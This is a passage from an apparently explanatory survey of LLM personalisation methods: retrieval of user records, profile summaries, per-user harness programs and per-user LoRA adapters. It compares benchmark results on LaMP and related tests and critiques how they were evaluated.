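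In training, PURPLE draws 32 lists for each request and puts each into a prompt. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the language model gives to the hidden text. Lists with above-average rewards become more probable. This reward is finer than ROUGE because two lists can lead to the same output even when one makes the hidden text much more likely.

This training uses the contextual bandit framework, which is common in recommender systems. A news site may choose a story for a visitor, record whether the visitor clicks, and adjust its later choices. It can't record whether the visitor would have clicked on a different story. PURPLE's task is easier because it can try many lists on the same stored request. The Plackett–Luce formula is also related to Bayesian Personalised Ranking (BPR). With two items and f = exp(x), the probability of drawing item i first is σ( x(i) − x(j) ),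 the same expression that BPR uses for a watched and an unwatched film.

When Yuan and colleagues removed the part of the network that relates candidate records to one another, citation accuracy with a small model fell from 66.2% to 61.3%. This supports their claim that the records should be judged together. In use, however, PURPLE takes the five records with the highest scores. Each record's score depends on all 20 candidates, but not on which ones have already been selected.

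People also compared outputs for 250 tweets. Evaluators who had seen part of the user's history preferred PURPLE to a recent competitor in 57.2% of cases. This is moderate evidence that its tweets sounded more like the user, though the users themselves did not judge them.

### Records from other people

A retriever has little to choose from when a journalist has only three old articles. *Retrieval Augmented Generation with Collaborative Filtering for Personalized Text Generation* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies collaborative filtering to this problem. Its system, CFRAG, is closest to the neighbourhood method. Netflix customers can be compared by their ratings of the same films, but two journalists rarely write the same article, so what they have in common can't be counted directly.

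CFRAG instead learns a user embedding from each history. It makes two altered copies of a history, by cutting out a stretch of it, masking some of the records or shuffling part of the order. Training brings the embeddings of the two copies closer together and pushes them away from those of other users. The system then finds the two to six users with the closest embeddings and searches each of their histories for five records. It scores a record by

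(1 − α) · cos(query, record) + α · cos(user, record),

where cos measures the similarity of two embeddings and α sets the weight of the user's general taste. A second model reranks the candidates and keeps five for the prompt. Both rankers learn from the quality of the final output, as in the work of Salemi, Kallumadi and Zamani.

With Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, CFRAG tagged 53.4% of films correctly, compared with 49.4% when Shi and colleagues restricted it to the user's own history. The average error in ratings fell from 0.34 to 0.28 stars. Headline scores rose only slightly, from 0.191 to 0.196. In a test on citations and scholarly titles, records from random users worked worse than records from similar ones, so the choice of neighbours matters.

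Their main example suggests that the extra records also help by supplying information about the news, which has nothing to do with the journalist's taste. An article refers to "she" and "his". The journalist's own history reveals only that "she" is Hillary Clinton, but articles by similar journalists reveal that "his" refers to Donald Trump.

The method also puts some users' records into other users' prompts. This may be acceptable for published articles but not for private emails. LaMP's email task would have raised the problem, but Shi and colleagues left it out because its data are not public. Comparing every pair among millions of users would also be slow, and *ClusterRAG* (2026) reduces the time needed by grouping users before it searches for similar ones.

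Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2025), in *Improving RAG for Personalization with Author Features and Contrastive Examples*, took the opposite approach and added samples from the least similar authors to show the model what is distinctive about the target author. They also listed the target author's most frequent words and grammatical patterns. Together, these additions raised ROUGE-1 for tweets from 0.437 to 0.501. Numerical descriptions, such as an average sentiment score, helped less and sometimes made results worse, because the model tended to exaggerate them.

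### Scores in 2026

Two papers from 2026 report more recent results. *Beyond Isolated Behaviors*, by Wang, Mou and colleagues, used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Their method, PHF-Compass, gives the model two embeddings instead of retrieved text, one for the user and one for a group of similar users. Yuan and colleagues tested PURPLE with models of several sizes, up to Llama-3-70B.

| Task and measure | Qwen, no history | Qwen, dense retrieval | Qwen, PHF-Compass | Llama-70B, dense retrieval | Llama-70B, PURPLE |
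|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, accuracy | 0.464 | 0.529 | 0.631 | 0.712 | 0.722 |
| Movie tags, accuracy | 0.366 | 0.490 | 0.531 | 0.566 | 0.570 |
| Ratings, mean absolute error (lower is better) | 0.498 | 0.414 | 0.260 | 0.238 | 0.236 |
| Headlines, ROUGE-1 | 0.145 | 0.171 | 0.193 | 0.186 | 0.188 |
| Scholarly titles, ROUGE-1 | 0.441 | 0.465 | 0.516 | 0.441 | 0.444 |
| Tweets, ROUGE-1 | 0.448 | 0.462 | 0.535 | 0.365 | 0.373 |

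Dense retrieval improved Qwen's results on every task. PHF-Compass did better, but some of its lead may come from training on the tasks, since the model with plain retrieval had no such training. With the large Llama model, PURPLE improved very little on dense retrieval. The Qwen and Llama models both date from 2024 and are far behind the best models of 2026, so a stronger model might score higher with any of these methods.

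Scores from different papers are hardly comparable, even for the same model and method. With Llama-3-8B and five records chosen by BM25, Shi and colleagues reported citation accuracy of 62.4%, while Yuan and colleagues reported 56.9%. Their ROUGE-1 scores for scholarly titles were 0.464 and 0.410, respectively. On both tasks, plain BM25 in the CFRAG paper beat PURPLE in its own paper. *Preference Heads in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested four other methods with the same Llama model, and each was off by at least 0.42 stars on average when predicting product ratings, compared with 0.33 for BM25 in the PURPLE paper. Differences in prompts and test data probably explain much of this.

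The evidence for trained retrievers is also mixed. In the CFRAG paper, the 2024 retriever did at least as well as an ordinary dense one on every task with Llama. In tests by Wang and colleagues, it did worse on all six tasks, sometimes only slightly. The F1 scores in the CFRAG paper are also almost certainly miscalculated, since they exactly equal the accuracy divided by the number of possible answers. We can be fairly confident that a user's relevant records help on most tasks. It is less clear whether more elaborate ways of choosing them help much, because each team sets up its own baselines, as was the case with the neural recommenders of the 2010s.

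### What shared words can show

If a model's output is closer to the hidden text when the model is given the user's own records than when it is given a stranger's, those records must contain information about what the user writes. ROUGE can show this, but it is a poor guide to whether the output is good. The wine journalist might like "Which $3 Red Should You Buy?" just as much as the published headline, but it scores zero because the two have no words in common. Changing "Best" to "Worst" in the published headline reverses its meaning and still gives a score of 0.9.

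Shallow imitation also scores well on this measure. Yazan and colleagues note that models tend to reproduce an author's frequent words and phrases without capturing the style. Their remedy includes a list of the author's frequent words, which would probably raise a score based on shared words whether or not the style improves.

Salemi and colleagues acknowledge that such measures leave the user out. They also warn that a model may have seen the public tweets, articles and papers in training. Their sample answer for the scholarly-title task is "Attention Is All You Need", one of the best-known titles in computer science, which most language models could supply without any user history. They included the email task partly because its data are not freely available online, but later researchers have mostly had to drop it for that reason.

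A more basic problem is that a person's writing doesn't necessarily show their preferences. An editor may have written the headline, and co-authors may have argued over the paper's title. LaMP assigns a news article with several authors to the first one. Even text a person wrote alone shows only what they did on one occasion, perhaps in a hurry. The difference is clearest in the tweet task, where ChatGPT rewrites a tweet and the model under test has to restore the original, including any slang and mistakes. This tests imitation reasonably well but gives little indication of how that person would like a question answered.

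The product-rating task has a different weakness. A review usually makes the reviewer's opinion clear, so a model can predict the star rating fairly well without knowing anything else about the reviewer. In the split by user, Salemi and colleagues' fine-tuned model missed by 0.275 stars without any history and 0.246 with retrieval.

### Longer texts and personal questions

*LongLaMP* (2024) extends the benchmark to longer writing: completing emails and writing abstracts, product reviews and posts on a topic. Retrieval raised ROUGE-1 by an average of 30.2% and ROUGE-L by 47.5%. These tasks are closer to what people ask of a chatbot, but ROUGE suits them even less, since there are many more ways to write a good review than a good headline. *Reasoning-Enhanced Self-Training for Long-Form Personalized Text Generation* (2025) therefore replaced ROUGE with a language model that scores each text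 against set criteria. This allows for different wording, but it relies on the kind of automatic judge that Balepur and colleagues found unable to predict what users liked.

LaMP-QA tests question answering rather than imitation. Each test contains a question, the same person's earlier questions, and a narrative explaining what the person needs to know. The model receives the questions but not the narrative. According to *Learning from Natural Language Feedback for Personalized Question Answering* (Salemi and Zamani, 2026), the narrative yields a list of aspects that a good answer should cover, and the answer is scored on how well it covers them. Suppose someone asks how to get rid of moss in a lawn, and the narrative mentions a dog and a dislike of chemicals. An answer would score well if it dealt with pet safety and offered a method without chemicals, whatever its wording.

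Salemi and Zamani also used these narratives for training. One model reads the narrative and criticises a draft answer. A second model revises the draft, then learns to write the revised answer directly. When tested without access to the narrative, the second model scored 13.6% higher than a model without personalisation and 3.6% higher than the best earlier personalised method. Human evaluators preferred its answers in 44% of comparisons with the earlier method, preferred the earlier method's in 23%, and rated the rest as ties.

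The aspects come from what the person said they wanted, so they are better evidence of preference than an old headline. But they cover only what the person thought to write down, and some may be impossible to infer from the history, such as the gardener's dog if no earlier question mentioned it.

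## Profile summaries: turning a history into a short description

The retrievers tested on LaMP put a user's old records into the prompt word for word. Describing the user in a few sentences is often simpler. Users can write the description themselves, and many chatbots have a settings page for this. Suppose a user enters "keep answers short". The model still has to infer how short, and whether this applies to answers about medication, but the user has at least stated a preference.

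Demographic prompting gives the model facts such as age, gender or education instead of a summary of the user's history. If the prompt describes Ingrid as a 41-year-old woman with a degree, the model has to predict what such women tend to want and apply that prediction to her. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) describes a way to check the prediction about the group. A model judges a text from the perspective of a group, such as women over a certain age, and the researchers compare its judgement with those of real people in that group. They repeat the comparison with no group in the prompt, because a model may resemble some groups by default. The demographic fact helps only if it improves the match. Even then, the test doesn't show whether Ingrid is typical of her group.

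How a prompt conveys the fact also matters. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) uses some prompts that name an ethnic group and others that give only a typical surname, from which the model has to infer the group. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) signalled age in several ways. On the AITA dataset, the average results for people aged 35 to 54 and people over 55 differed by 0.009 when the user's message stated the age, and by 0.019 in the opposite direction when a human-written history conveyed it. Both differences are small, but the direction would not change with the cue if the model had a stable representation of what older people want.

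### Summaries written in advance

Ingrid's user history contains much more about her than her age, and a model can condense it. The standard early example is *Integrating Summarization and Retrieval for Enhanced Personalization via Large Language Models*, by Richardson, Kar and colleagues (2023), most of whom worked on Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, which has to answer quickly. Their small model, FlanT5-base, took about 125 milliseconds per request but could read only 512 tokens, which on some tasks left room for just four records. A dense retriever would have added 10 to 30 seconds, so they used BM25. They also worried that retrieval loses the information in the records it doesn't select, and that it helps little when a user has few records.

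Their solution was to do the slow work beforehand. A larger model reads the user history and writes a summary s, which the system stores. When a request x arrives, the system builds

prompt = C( x, R( Q(x), H, k ), s ),

where Q, R and C search the history H and assemble the prompt as in LaMP. They set k, the number of retrieved records, to 0 or 1 to make room for the summary, and fine-tuned FlanT5 on the resulting prompts.

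The larger model's instructions for the summary depended on the task. For scholars, it described research interests. For journalists, it described a template for their headlines and was told not to be generic. For product reviewers, it gave only the most common score in positive reviews and the most common score in negative ones. The table shows results with summaries by GPT-3.5, which was the model behind ChatGPT at the time.

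| Task and measure | No history | 1 record | 4 records | Summary only | Summary and 1 record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, accuracy | 0.516 | 0.650 | 0.709 | 0.738 | 0.743 |
| Headlines, ROUGE-1 | 0.152 | 0.177 | 0.188 | 0.170 | 0.181 |
| Scholarly titles, ROUGE-1 | 0.424 | 0.447 | 0.448 | 0.424 | 0.448 |
| Tweets, ROUGE-1 | 0.510 | 0.502 | 0.513 | 0.510 | 0.512 |

Richardson and colleagues conclude that a summary lets a system retrieve 75% fewer records without loss on five of six tasks. This is convincing for citations, where the summary alone beat four records. A list of research interests is most of what one needs to guess which paper a scholar would cite. The conclusion overstates the summary's value for titles and tweets, where the summary added nothing by itself. On titles, one record did about as well as four even without the summary. They also suggest that new users could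 start with a summary drawn from other applications or from their own description, but they did not test this.

### What a summary keeps and drops

Suppose Ingrid's history with a chatbot contains these records.

| Month | Record |
|---|---|
| January | Asks for a vegetarian menu for her sister's birthday |
| March | Asks for gentle exercises after a knee operation |
| April | "Too long. Just the steps, please." |
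| June | Asks how to explain fractions to a nine-year-old, and says that pizza slices didn't work |
| September | "Knee is fine again. Ran 5 km yesterday!" |
| October | "Steps only, no introduction." |

A bad summary might read: "Ingrid is a vegetarian mother with a knee injury. She is interested in cooking, fitness and education, and appreciates clear, helpful answers." The vegetarian menu was for her sister, the child may be a pupil, and the knee has healed. Almost anybody "appreciates clear, helpful answers", and the summary omits the one preference she expressed twice.

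A better summary would be: "Wants steps only, without an introduction (asked twice). Had a knee operation in spring, running again since September. Has explained fractions to a nine-year-old, relationship unknown; pizza examples failed. Once planned a vegetarian menu for her sister; own diet unknown." It is nearly twice as long, but it separates what Ingrid wrote from what one might infer. It still leaves out the menu, the exercises and nearly all of her wording, so it would be little help in writing a message that sounds like her.

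Ingrid can read either text and delete the word "vegetarian". *Bridging Textual Profiles and Latent User Embeddings for Personalization* (2026) presents such profiles as attractive mainly because they are easy to inspect and edit. She could also use the text with another company's model, whereas a user embedding normally works only with the system it was trained for.

But if she never looks at the summary, the mistake is worse than it would have been in the raw records. The January request shows whom the menu was for, but a model that reads only "vegetarian" lacks that information and may leave meat out of every recipe from then on. A summary also goes out of date without any sign of it. In December, a summary written in April would still warn against running unless the system had rewritten it. Product memories such as ChatGPT's have the same problem.

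### Training the writer

Richardson and colleagues simply asked a model for a good summary. Later researchers trained the model that writes the profile, usually by rewarding profiles that improved results on a particular task. LangPTune, for example, trains a model to write profiles that improve recommendations. This kind of training requires correct answers for each task, and the model may learn to record only what is useful for that task.

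In June 2026, Ju, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-supervised User Profile Generation for Personalization*, proposed a training signal that comes from the user history alone. Their method, BUMP, shows the writer a user's 15 latest records except for the very last, which it hides. A good profile should make the hidden record recognisable as this user's, and the hidden record should make the profile recognisable too. A second model, the judge, tests both:

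- Given the profile, the judge ranks the hidden record among records from eight other users.
- Given the hidden record, the judge ranks the profile among the profiles of eight other users.

In each ranking, a summary scores 1 / log₂(rank + 1), which is 1 for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.5 for third. Suppose Ingrid's hidden record is a request for a half-marathon plan, "steps only". The better summary might come first in both rankings and score 2 in total. The bad one, which lists an injured knee and a love of helpful answers, might come second and third and score 1.13.

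The ranking by profile alone would tolerate a vague text that suits many people. The reverse ranking penalises this, because other users' profiles then fit the record just as well. The writer could still raise its score by padding the profile with anything that might prove relevant, so BUMP subtracts a penalty for length:

exp( α · max(0, n − T) / T ) − 1,

where n is the number of tokens, T is the permitted length and α sets how steeply the penalty rises. For each user the writer produces eight profiles, and training makes the ones with above-average rewards more probable. BUMP+, a harder version, takes half of the rival profiles from users with similar histories.

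Ju and colleagues used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, as both writer and judge. They tested the profiles by adding them to the prompts of another copy of the model, which they fine-tuned on LaMP's tasks. This fine-tuning used the correct answers, which had not been used to train the writer.

| Task and measure | No history | 15 raw records | Untrained writer | Gemini 3 Pro as writer | Writer trained on the task | BUMP+ |
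|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, accuracy | 0.532 | 0.803 | 0.652 | 0.785 | 0.793 | 0.801 |
| Movie tags, accuracy | 0.565 | 0.888 | 0.713 | 0.880 | 0.889 | 0.899 |
| Ratings, mean absolute error (lower is better) | 0.252 | 0.211 | 0.236 | 0.222 | 0.218 | 0.214 |
| Headlines, ROUGE-1 | 0.160 | 0.210 | 0.183 | 0.195 | 0.200 | 0.199 |
| Scholarly titles, ROUGE-1 | 0.441 | 0.498 | 0.463 | 0.486 | 0.491 | 0.494 |
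| Tweets, ROUGE-1 | 0.511 | 0.542 | 0.520 | 0.526 | 0.533 | 0.536 |

Training helps. The main result is that BUMP+ did about as well as the writer trained on each task's answers, without needing those answers. Both rankings contributed. Removing the reverse ranking from plain BUMP lowered citation accuracy from 80.9% to 79.9%, and removing the other ranking instead lowered it to 79.0%.

BUMP's win over Gemini 3 Pro, a much larger model, is less impressive because Gemini was instructed to write two or three sentences, while BUMP's profiles could run to several hundred tokens. When Ju and colleagues limited BUMP's profiles to 100 tokens, its citation accuracy fell to 78.5%, the same as Gemini's, and it did worse than Gemini on the other five tasks.

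The raw records beat BUMP+ on every task except movie tagging. Ju and colleagues write that BUMP+ also beat the raw records on citations and ratings, but their table shows the raw records slightly ahead on both. The gap is widest in the writing tasks, which Ju and colleagues attribute partly to ROUGE, because it rewards the exact words that a description leaves out. The case for a profile is therefore mostly efficiency, since a system can write it once and reuse it for every request. Ju and colleagues also present the profiles as transferable between tasks and models, but they trained on each LaMP task separately and tested with one family of models.

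### Which part of a history does the work

In *Understanding the Role of User Profile*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2024) examined which parts of a LaMP record help. Most records consist of an input, such as an article, and the user's output, such as its headline. They combined inputs from one sample of records with outputs from another, so that an article might appear with a different article's headline.

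Mismatching the inputs and outputs did surprisingly little harm as long as the outputs came from the right user. Only product ratings needed the correct pairs, because a "4" means nothing without the review. On the other tasks tested, leaving out the inputs worked as well or better, partly because more outputs then fitted into the prompt. On movie tags, it raised F1 from 0.571 to 0.626. The order of the records had a smaller effect. Headlines scored 0.161 with the most relevant record first and 0.152 with it last.

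These were small models with short prompts, so the effect of order in particular may not hold for current models. But the main finding helps explain the results for summaries. A description of what a journalist writes about mostly preserves the inputs, while the benefit comes from the headlines themselves. For Ingrid, the finding suggests keeping a sample of answers she accepted or messages she wrote, as well as a list of her topics.

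### Choosing just enough records

Another way to save space is to keep the records intact and use fewer of them. In *Less Is Personal*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked how few records each request needs. They call the result a minimal sufficient profile, although it is an ordered selection of raw records with no description.

Their system, ENOUGH, starts with no records and repeatedly chooses between adding one and stopping. It values a selection S by

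J(S) = gain + 0.4 × specificity − 0.1 × cost.

Gain measures how much the user's records raise the log-probability of the hidden answer, compared with a prompt without records. Specificity measures how much more the user's records help than similar records from other people. The third measure is the number of extra tokens, relative to a fixed budget.

If Ingrid asks how many grams are in a cup of flour, the system should stop at once, without adding any records. If she asks for a warm-up before a run, her September message about the knee might have a gain of 0.8, a specificity of 0.3 and a cost of 0.5, so J = 0.8 + 0.12 − 0.05 = 0.87. Adding the exercises from March might raise the gain only to 0.82, lower the specificity to 0.25 and double the cost to 1.0, so J = 0.82 + 0.10 − 0.10 = 0.82. Because J would fall, the system should stop after the first record.

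Calculating these values requires the hidden answer, which is available only in training. Liu and colleagues therefore used the language model to score many short selections from 20 candidate records, and trained a small network to predict the eventual value of each choice. The prediction accounts for later choices because a record that helps little by itself may be useful together with another.

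The paper compares ENOUGH with eight other retrieval methods, including PURPLE, which always selects five records. With the open model Qwen3.5-9B, ENOUGH tagged 53.9% of films correctly and PURPLE 52.1%. On citations, ENOUGH reached 68.6%, against 67.1% for the best competitor. It came first on every task and measure, and the records it selected averaged 510 tokens, compared with 905 for PURPLE. The reduction in tokens is a firmer result than the leads in performance, which are modest and come from a number of runs that the paper gives as ten in one place and three in another.

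With five personal records chosen by plain dense retrieval, the answer was worse than with no records in 23.2% of cases. With ten, it was worse in 31.7%, and average quality also fell. ENOUGH's more careful selection reduced the share of worse answers to 15%.

Liu and colleagues also replaced the selected records with similar ones from other users. More than half of the gain in probability remained (0.024 of 0.041 per token). Much of the benefit of "personal" records therefore seems to come from having a relevant example, whoever wrote it. Wu and colleagues had found that other people's similar records helped on only two of six tasks, but they searched a pool no larger than one user's history, so their matches were probably less close.

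### From a description to a program

With a summary, the answering model has to work out when a fact about the user matters. *HYPERHARNESS* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) replaces the summary with a short program for each user. The program is part of an agent's harness, the code around a language model that controls what the model reads from memory and what instructions it receives. One function searches the user's history, and another writes guidance on how to use the results.

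GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model, writes the program after reading the user's history. Nobody knows what the ideal program for a person looks like, so Tan and colleagues scored the programs of a set of training users by how well another model answered with them. They left every model's weights unchanged and had GPT-6 Sol revise the shared instructions and code from which it writes the programs. They normally kept a revision if it raised the average score. After up to ten rounds they froze the instructions, and each new user got a program without further trials.

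The programs differ in how they work as well as in the facts they contain. One user liked Spanish family comedy and dance, so that user's program always searches for those when ranking recommendations. Another user had scattered interests, so the program looks for a cue among the candidates, such as the hashtag #LatinMusic, before it searches for music. A third program holds the exact counts of a reviewer's 738 past ratings, calculates a median of four stars, and includes a note to the model that this is weak evidence because the ratings vary so much. A prose summary would probably have recorded only that the reviewer usually gives four stars.

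On PersonaMemv3, a test of personalised assistants, the average scores out of 100 were:

| Answering model | No history | Running summary | Recent history in full | HyperHarness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 45.5 | 44.5 | 48.6 | 54.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 47.5 | 49.0 | 51.7 | 52.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 53.9 | 57.8 | 55.8 | 58.6 |

Across three benchmarks and three answering models, HyperHarness came first in seven of nine combinations and second in the other two. With the smallest model, it used about 2,100 tokens per request, including those used to write the program, compared with 38,200 for the full recent history. Part of its lead came from leaving personal information out. On tasks that test this, it scored 77.7, compared with 63.0 for the full history.

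The running summary, which the system updated after every 20 events, did worse than no history with the smallest model but came second with GPT-5.6 Luna. Tan and colleagues attribute the poor results to smaller models losing detail each time they compress the history. The comparison is therefore somewhat uneven, because the smaller models wrote their own summaries while GPT-6 Sol wrote the programs for every answering model. With GPT-5.6 Luna, which wrote good summaries, HyperHarness beat the running summary by less than a point.

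The method was also less reliable for people unlike those it was trained on. When Tan and colleagues tested it on separate clusters of users, it still scored highest on two benchmarks. On the third, where the task is to predict home purchases and reviews from other kinds of shopping, training made the smallest model's results worse, and using the full history worked better. An engineer can read the programs and find the line that causes a mistake, but for Ingrid, deleting "vegetarian" from a paragraph would be much easier.

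## OPPU: a small set of weights for each user

Training condenses Ingrid's history into an adapter, a few million numbers that software adds to the model's weights whenever she sends a request. The adapter contains no text that she could delete. It can learn from her whole history, whereas a retriever selects only a few records, but each user needs a separate adapter.

### How LoRA works

A language model consists largely of matrices. Each matrix W turns a list of numbers x into another list, Wx. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every number in W. LoRA, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, freezes W and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product it adds to W:

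h = (W + BA)x = Wx + BAx.

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, A has r rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 4,096 rows and r columns. The number r, called the rank, is often as low as 8. A reduces the input to r numbers, and B turns these into the 4,096 numbers of the output.

In a toy example with lists of three numbers and rank 1, x = (2, 1, 0) and Wx = (3, 1, 2). If A is (1, 0, 1), then Ax = 2. If B is (0, 0.5, −0.5), then BAx = (0, 1, −1), and the output changes from Wx to Wx + BAx = (3, 2, 1). For any input where Ax is zero, the output is still Wx.

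Matrix factorisation saves space in the same way. Each number in BA is the dot product of a row of B and a column of A, just as a predicted film rating is the dot product of a user's vector and a film's. LoRA works if the change a user needs is simple enough to write as BA, however complicated W is.

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, its adapter has 2 × 8 × 4,096 = 65,536 weights, or about 0.4% as many. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, so adapting two such matrices in each layer takes 64 pairs of A and B, with a total of 4.2 million weights. At 16 bits per weight, the adapters take up 8.4 MB per user, or 8.4 TB for a million users. Separate copies of the whole model would take up about 14,000 TB.

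### One adapter per user

In *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*, Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained an adapter of this size for each user. They called the method OPPU, for One PEFT Per User. PEFT stands for parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the family of methods that includes LoRA.

Llama-2-7B first learns the task from other people's data, for example how to tag films. OPPU then freezes the model and trains an adapter on one user's records by minimising

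L(u) = − Σ log P( y | x; W + B(u)A(u) ),

where the sum runs over the user's past inputs x and outputs y. If someone has often chosen "based on a book", the adapter makes that tag more probable. The histories for citations and tweets contain no suitable pairs of inputs and outputs, so there the adapter learns to predict the next token of the user's own texts. The prompt can also include retrieved records or a profile. During training, OPPU retrieves only records older than the one the model is learning to predict.

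Tan and colleagues tested OPPU on LaMP, using the 100 users with the longest histories for each task. Those histories averaged between 56 and 960 records, depending on the task.

| Task and measure | No history | 4 records | Adapter only | Adapter and 4 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, accuracy | 0.659 | 0.691 | 0.683 | 0.723 |
| Movie tags, accuracy | 0.478 | 0.622 | 0.600 | 0.645 |
| Ratings, mean absolute error (lower is better) | 0.223 | 0.232 | 0.179 | 0.223 |
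| Headlines, ROUGE-1 | 0.186 | 0.198 | 0.191 | 0.199 |
| Scholarly titles, ROUGE-1 | 0.476 | 0.499 | 0.519 | 0.526 |
| Tweets, ROUGE-1 | 0.527 | 0.562 | 0.539 | 0.581 |

Tan and colleagues' conclusion that OPPU beats all the earlier methods holds only for its best combinations with retrieval or a profile. The adapter alone did better than retrieving four records only on ratings and titles. Adding it to the four records improved results on every task, though hardly at all on headlines. Some of the tests were very small. The rating test had 112 reviews, so the difference between average errors of 0.232 and 0.179 comes to six stars in total.

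The adapter's advantage was clearer when the history contained nothing close to the request. Tan and colleagues cut each history down to the 100 records least similar to the request. ROUGE-1 for scholarly titles fell from 0.505 to 0.475 with one retrieved record, which was no better than with no history, and from 0.519 to 0.493 with the adapter alone.

Adapters seem to need examples with both the input and the output. An adapter trained only on a user's tags reached 49.9% accuracy, compared with 60.0% for one trained on the tags and the film descriptions. But Wu and colleagues found that in prompts, outputs alone worked as well as complete examples, or better.

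An adapter trained this way on Ingrid's messages to a chatbot would make the model write like her, but not necessarily answer her the way she likes.

### Cheaper ways to make an adapter

*Personalized Pieces* (Tan, Liu and Jiang, 2024) reports that OPPU needed about 20 minutes on one graphics processor to train a product-rating adapter and 17 MB to store it, the space taken up by 4.2 million 32-bit weights. The paper's alternative method trains adapters for only 50 people, called "sharers", and assembles everyone else's from parts of those adapters.

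The system chooses sharers by grouping users by the embeddings of their histories and taking the most active user in each of 50 groups. It splits each sharer's adapter into pieces, each consisting of the B and A pair for one adapted matrix. Each piece gets a gate, a vector trained for about 50 steps to indicate which inputs the piece suits.

When a new user arrives, the model reads that person's history. At each layer, the system compares the numbers passing through the model with every gate, adds up the similarities over the tokens, and keeps the pieces with the highest scores α. It combines them as

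ΔW = Σ w(s) B(s)A(s), with w(s) proportional to exp( α(s) / √n ),

where n is the length of the vectors. If n is 4,096 and two pieces score 12 and 4, the weights are 0.53 and 0.47, so even a clear preference produces a nearly even mixture. The output of this layer then determines the choice at the next. The system repeats this for every record in the history and averages the results. It trains nothing for the new user and stores only the names of the chosen pieces and their weights.

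Tan and colleagues report that the assembled adapters averaged 99.28% of OPPU's performance on classification tasks, with a seventh of the computation and a thirty-eighth of the storage, or about 0.45 MB per user. Without retrieval, they did better than OPPU on citations (59.2% against 56.0%) but worse on movie tags (41.0% against 46.3%).

In October 2025, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork*, removed the fixed set of pieces as well. A hypernetwork is a neural network whose output is the weights of another network. Theirs works in four steps:

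1. A language model summarises the user's history, and a retriever adds the two records most relevant to the request.
2. An embedding model turns this text into a vector e.
3. The system attaches to e a learned vector for the layer l and another for the type of matrix m.
4. The hypernetwork f converts the result into a pair of matrices, (A, B) = f(e, m, l), and does so for every position in the model.

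In training, the system inserts the generated adapter into the frozen model, measures how well the model predicts the user's later records, and adjusts f to reduce the error. The hypernetwork can then make an adapter for a user who was not in the training data. This took 0.57 seconds, compared with 20.44 seconds for OPPU on the same model. Training the hypernetwork took about seven and a half hours, which Tan and colleagues say is recovered after 1,450 users. Performance improved when the people in the training data were more varied, but hardly improved when there were more of them.

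The hypernetwork was tested with Qwen2.5-7B on users absent from training. Averaged over three classification tasks, accuracy was 58.0% with the hypernetwork, 56.8% with OPPU and 57.5% with the full history in the prompt. Each request took 462 milliseconds with the full history and 40 milliseconds with the adapter generated by the hypernetwork. Over six writing tasks, the hypernetwork had the highest average ROUGE-1, at 0.322, ahead of a profile in the prompt at 0.312, but both average 0.299 when tweets are excluded. The hypernetwork's clearest weakness was predicting product ratings, where its average error was 0.383 stars, compared with 0.281 for OPPU.

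TAP-PER, the system in *Beyond Retrieval* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026), stores much less for each user. It learns eight vectors of 4,096 numbers each and places them before the request as if they were eight extra tokens. These 32,768 numbers are a kind of user embedding and take 66 KB at 16 bits each, less than a hundredth of the size of an OPPU adapter. All users share another 205 million weights, which include a LoRA adapter that helps the model use the vectors.

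A second set of eight vectors depends on the request. A small network gives each past record a relevance score s and then lowers it for age:

s′ = s − λ₁ log(1 + time elapsed) − λ₂ log(1 + number of places back in the history).

The system turns these scores into weights and uses them to compute a weighted average of the records' embeddings. It then converts the average into eight vectors and adds them to the user's own vectors. The system learns λ₁ and λ₂ during training. If λ₁ were 0.5 and λ₂ were 0, with time measured in days, yesterday's record would count about four times as much as an equally relevant one from a month ago.

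To do this, TAP-PER keeps an embedding of every record. A thousand records take 8.2 MB, almost exactly as much as the adapter TAP-PER is meant to replace. It therefore saves a lot of storage for users with short histories but none for the heaviest users, unless it compresses or discards old records.

Cao and colleagues compared all these methods on Llama-3.1-8B, again with the most active LaMP users. OPPU, Pieces and the hypernetwork ran without retrieved text in the prompt.

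| Task and measure | No history | 4 records | OPPU | Pieces | Hypernetwork | TAP-PER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, accuracy | 0.642 | 0.659 | 0.654 | 0.626 | 0.724 | 0.732 |
| Movie tags, accuracy | 0.595 | 0.598 | 0.679 | 0.440 | 0.645 | 0.751 |
| Ratings, mean absolute error (lower is better) | 0.286 | 0.393 | 0.218 | 0.393 | 0.201 | 0.170 |
| Headlines, ROUGE-1 | 0.202 | 0.201 | 0.202 | 0.188 | 0.209 | 0.219 |
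| Scholarly titles, ROUGE-1 | 0.512 | 0.516 | 0.502 | 0.457 | 0.495 | 0.538 |

TAP-PER came first on every task, but some of the methods it was compared with look suspiciously weak. Pieces did worse than a model given no user history on all five tasks, although it had done better than such a model in all of its own tests. Adding a retrieved record to OPPU lowered its accuracy on movie tags from 67.9% to 54.2%, whereas in the original study it raised accuracy from 60.0% to 62.6%. With a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, TAP-PER scored lower on scholarly titles than simply retrieving two records.

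### Retrieval compared with adapters

Salemi and Zamani (2024), in *Comparing Retrieval-Augmentation and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Privacy-Preserving Personalization*, compared the two approaches on all seven LaMP tasks. They used FlanT5-XXL, a model with 11 billion weights, and trained each adapter only on one person's records, without first training the model on the task with other people's data. The test covered ordinary users as well as very active ones, and required 37,560 adapters and 18 TB of disk space.

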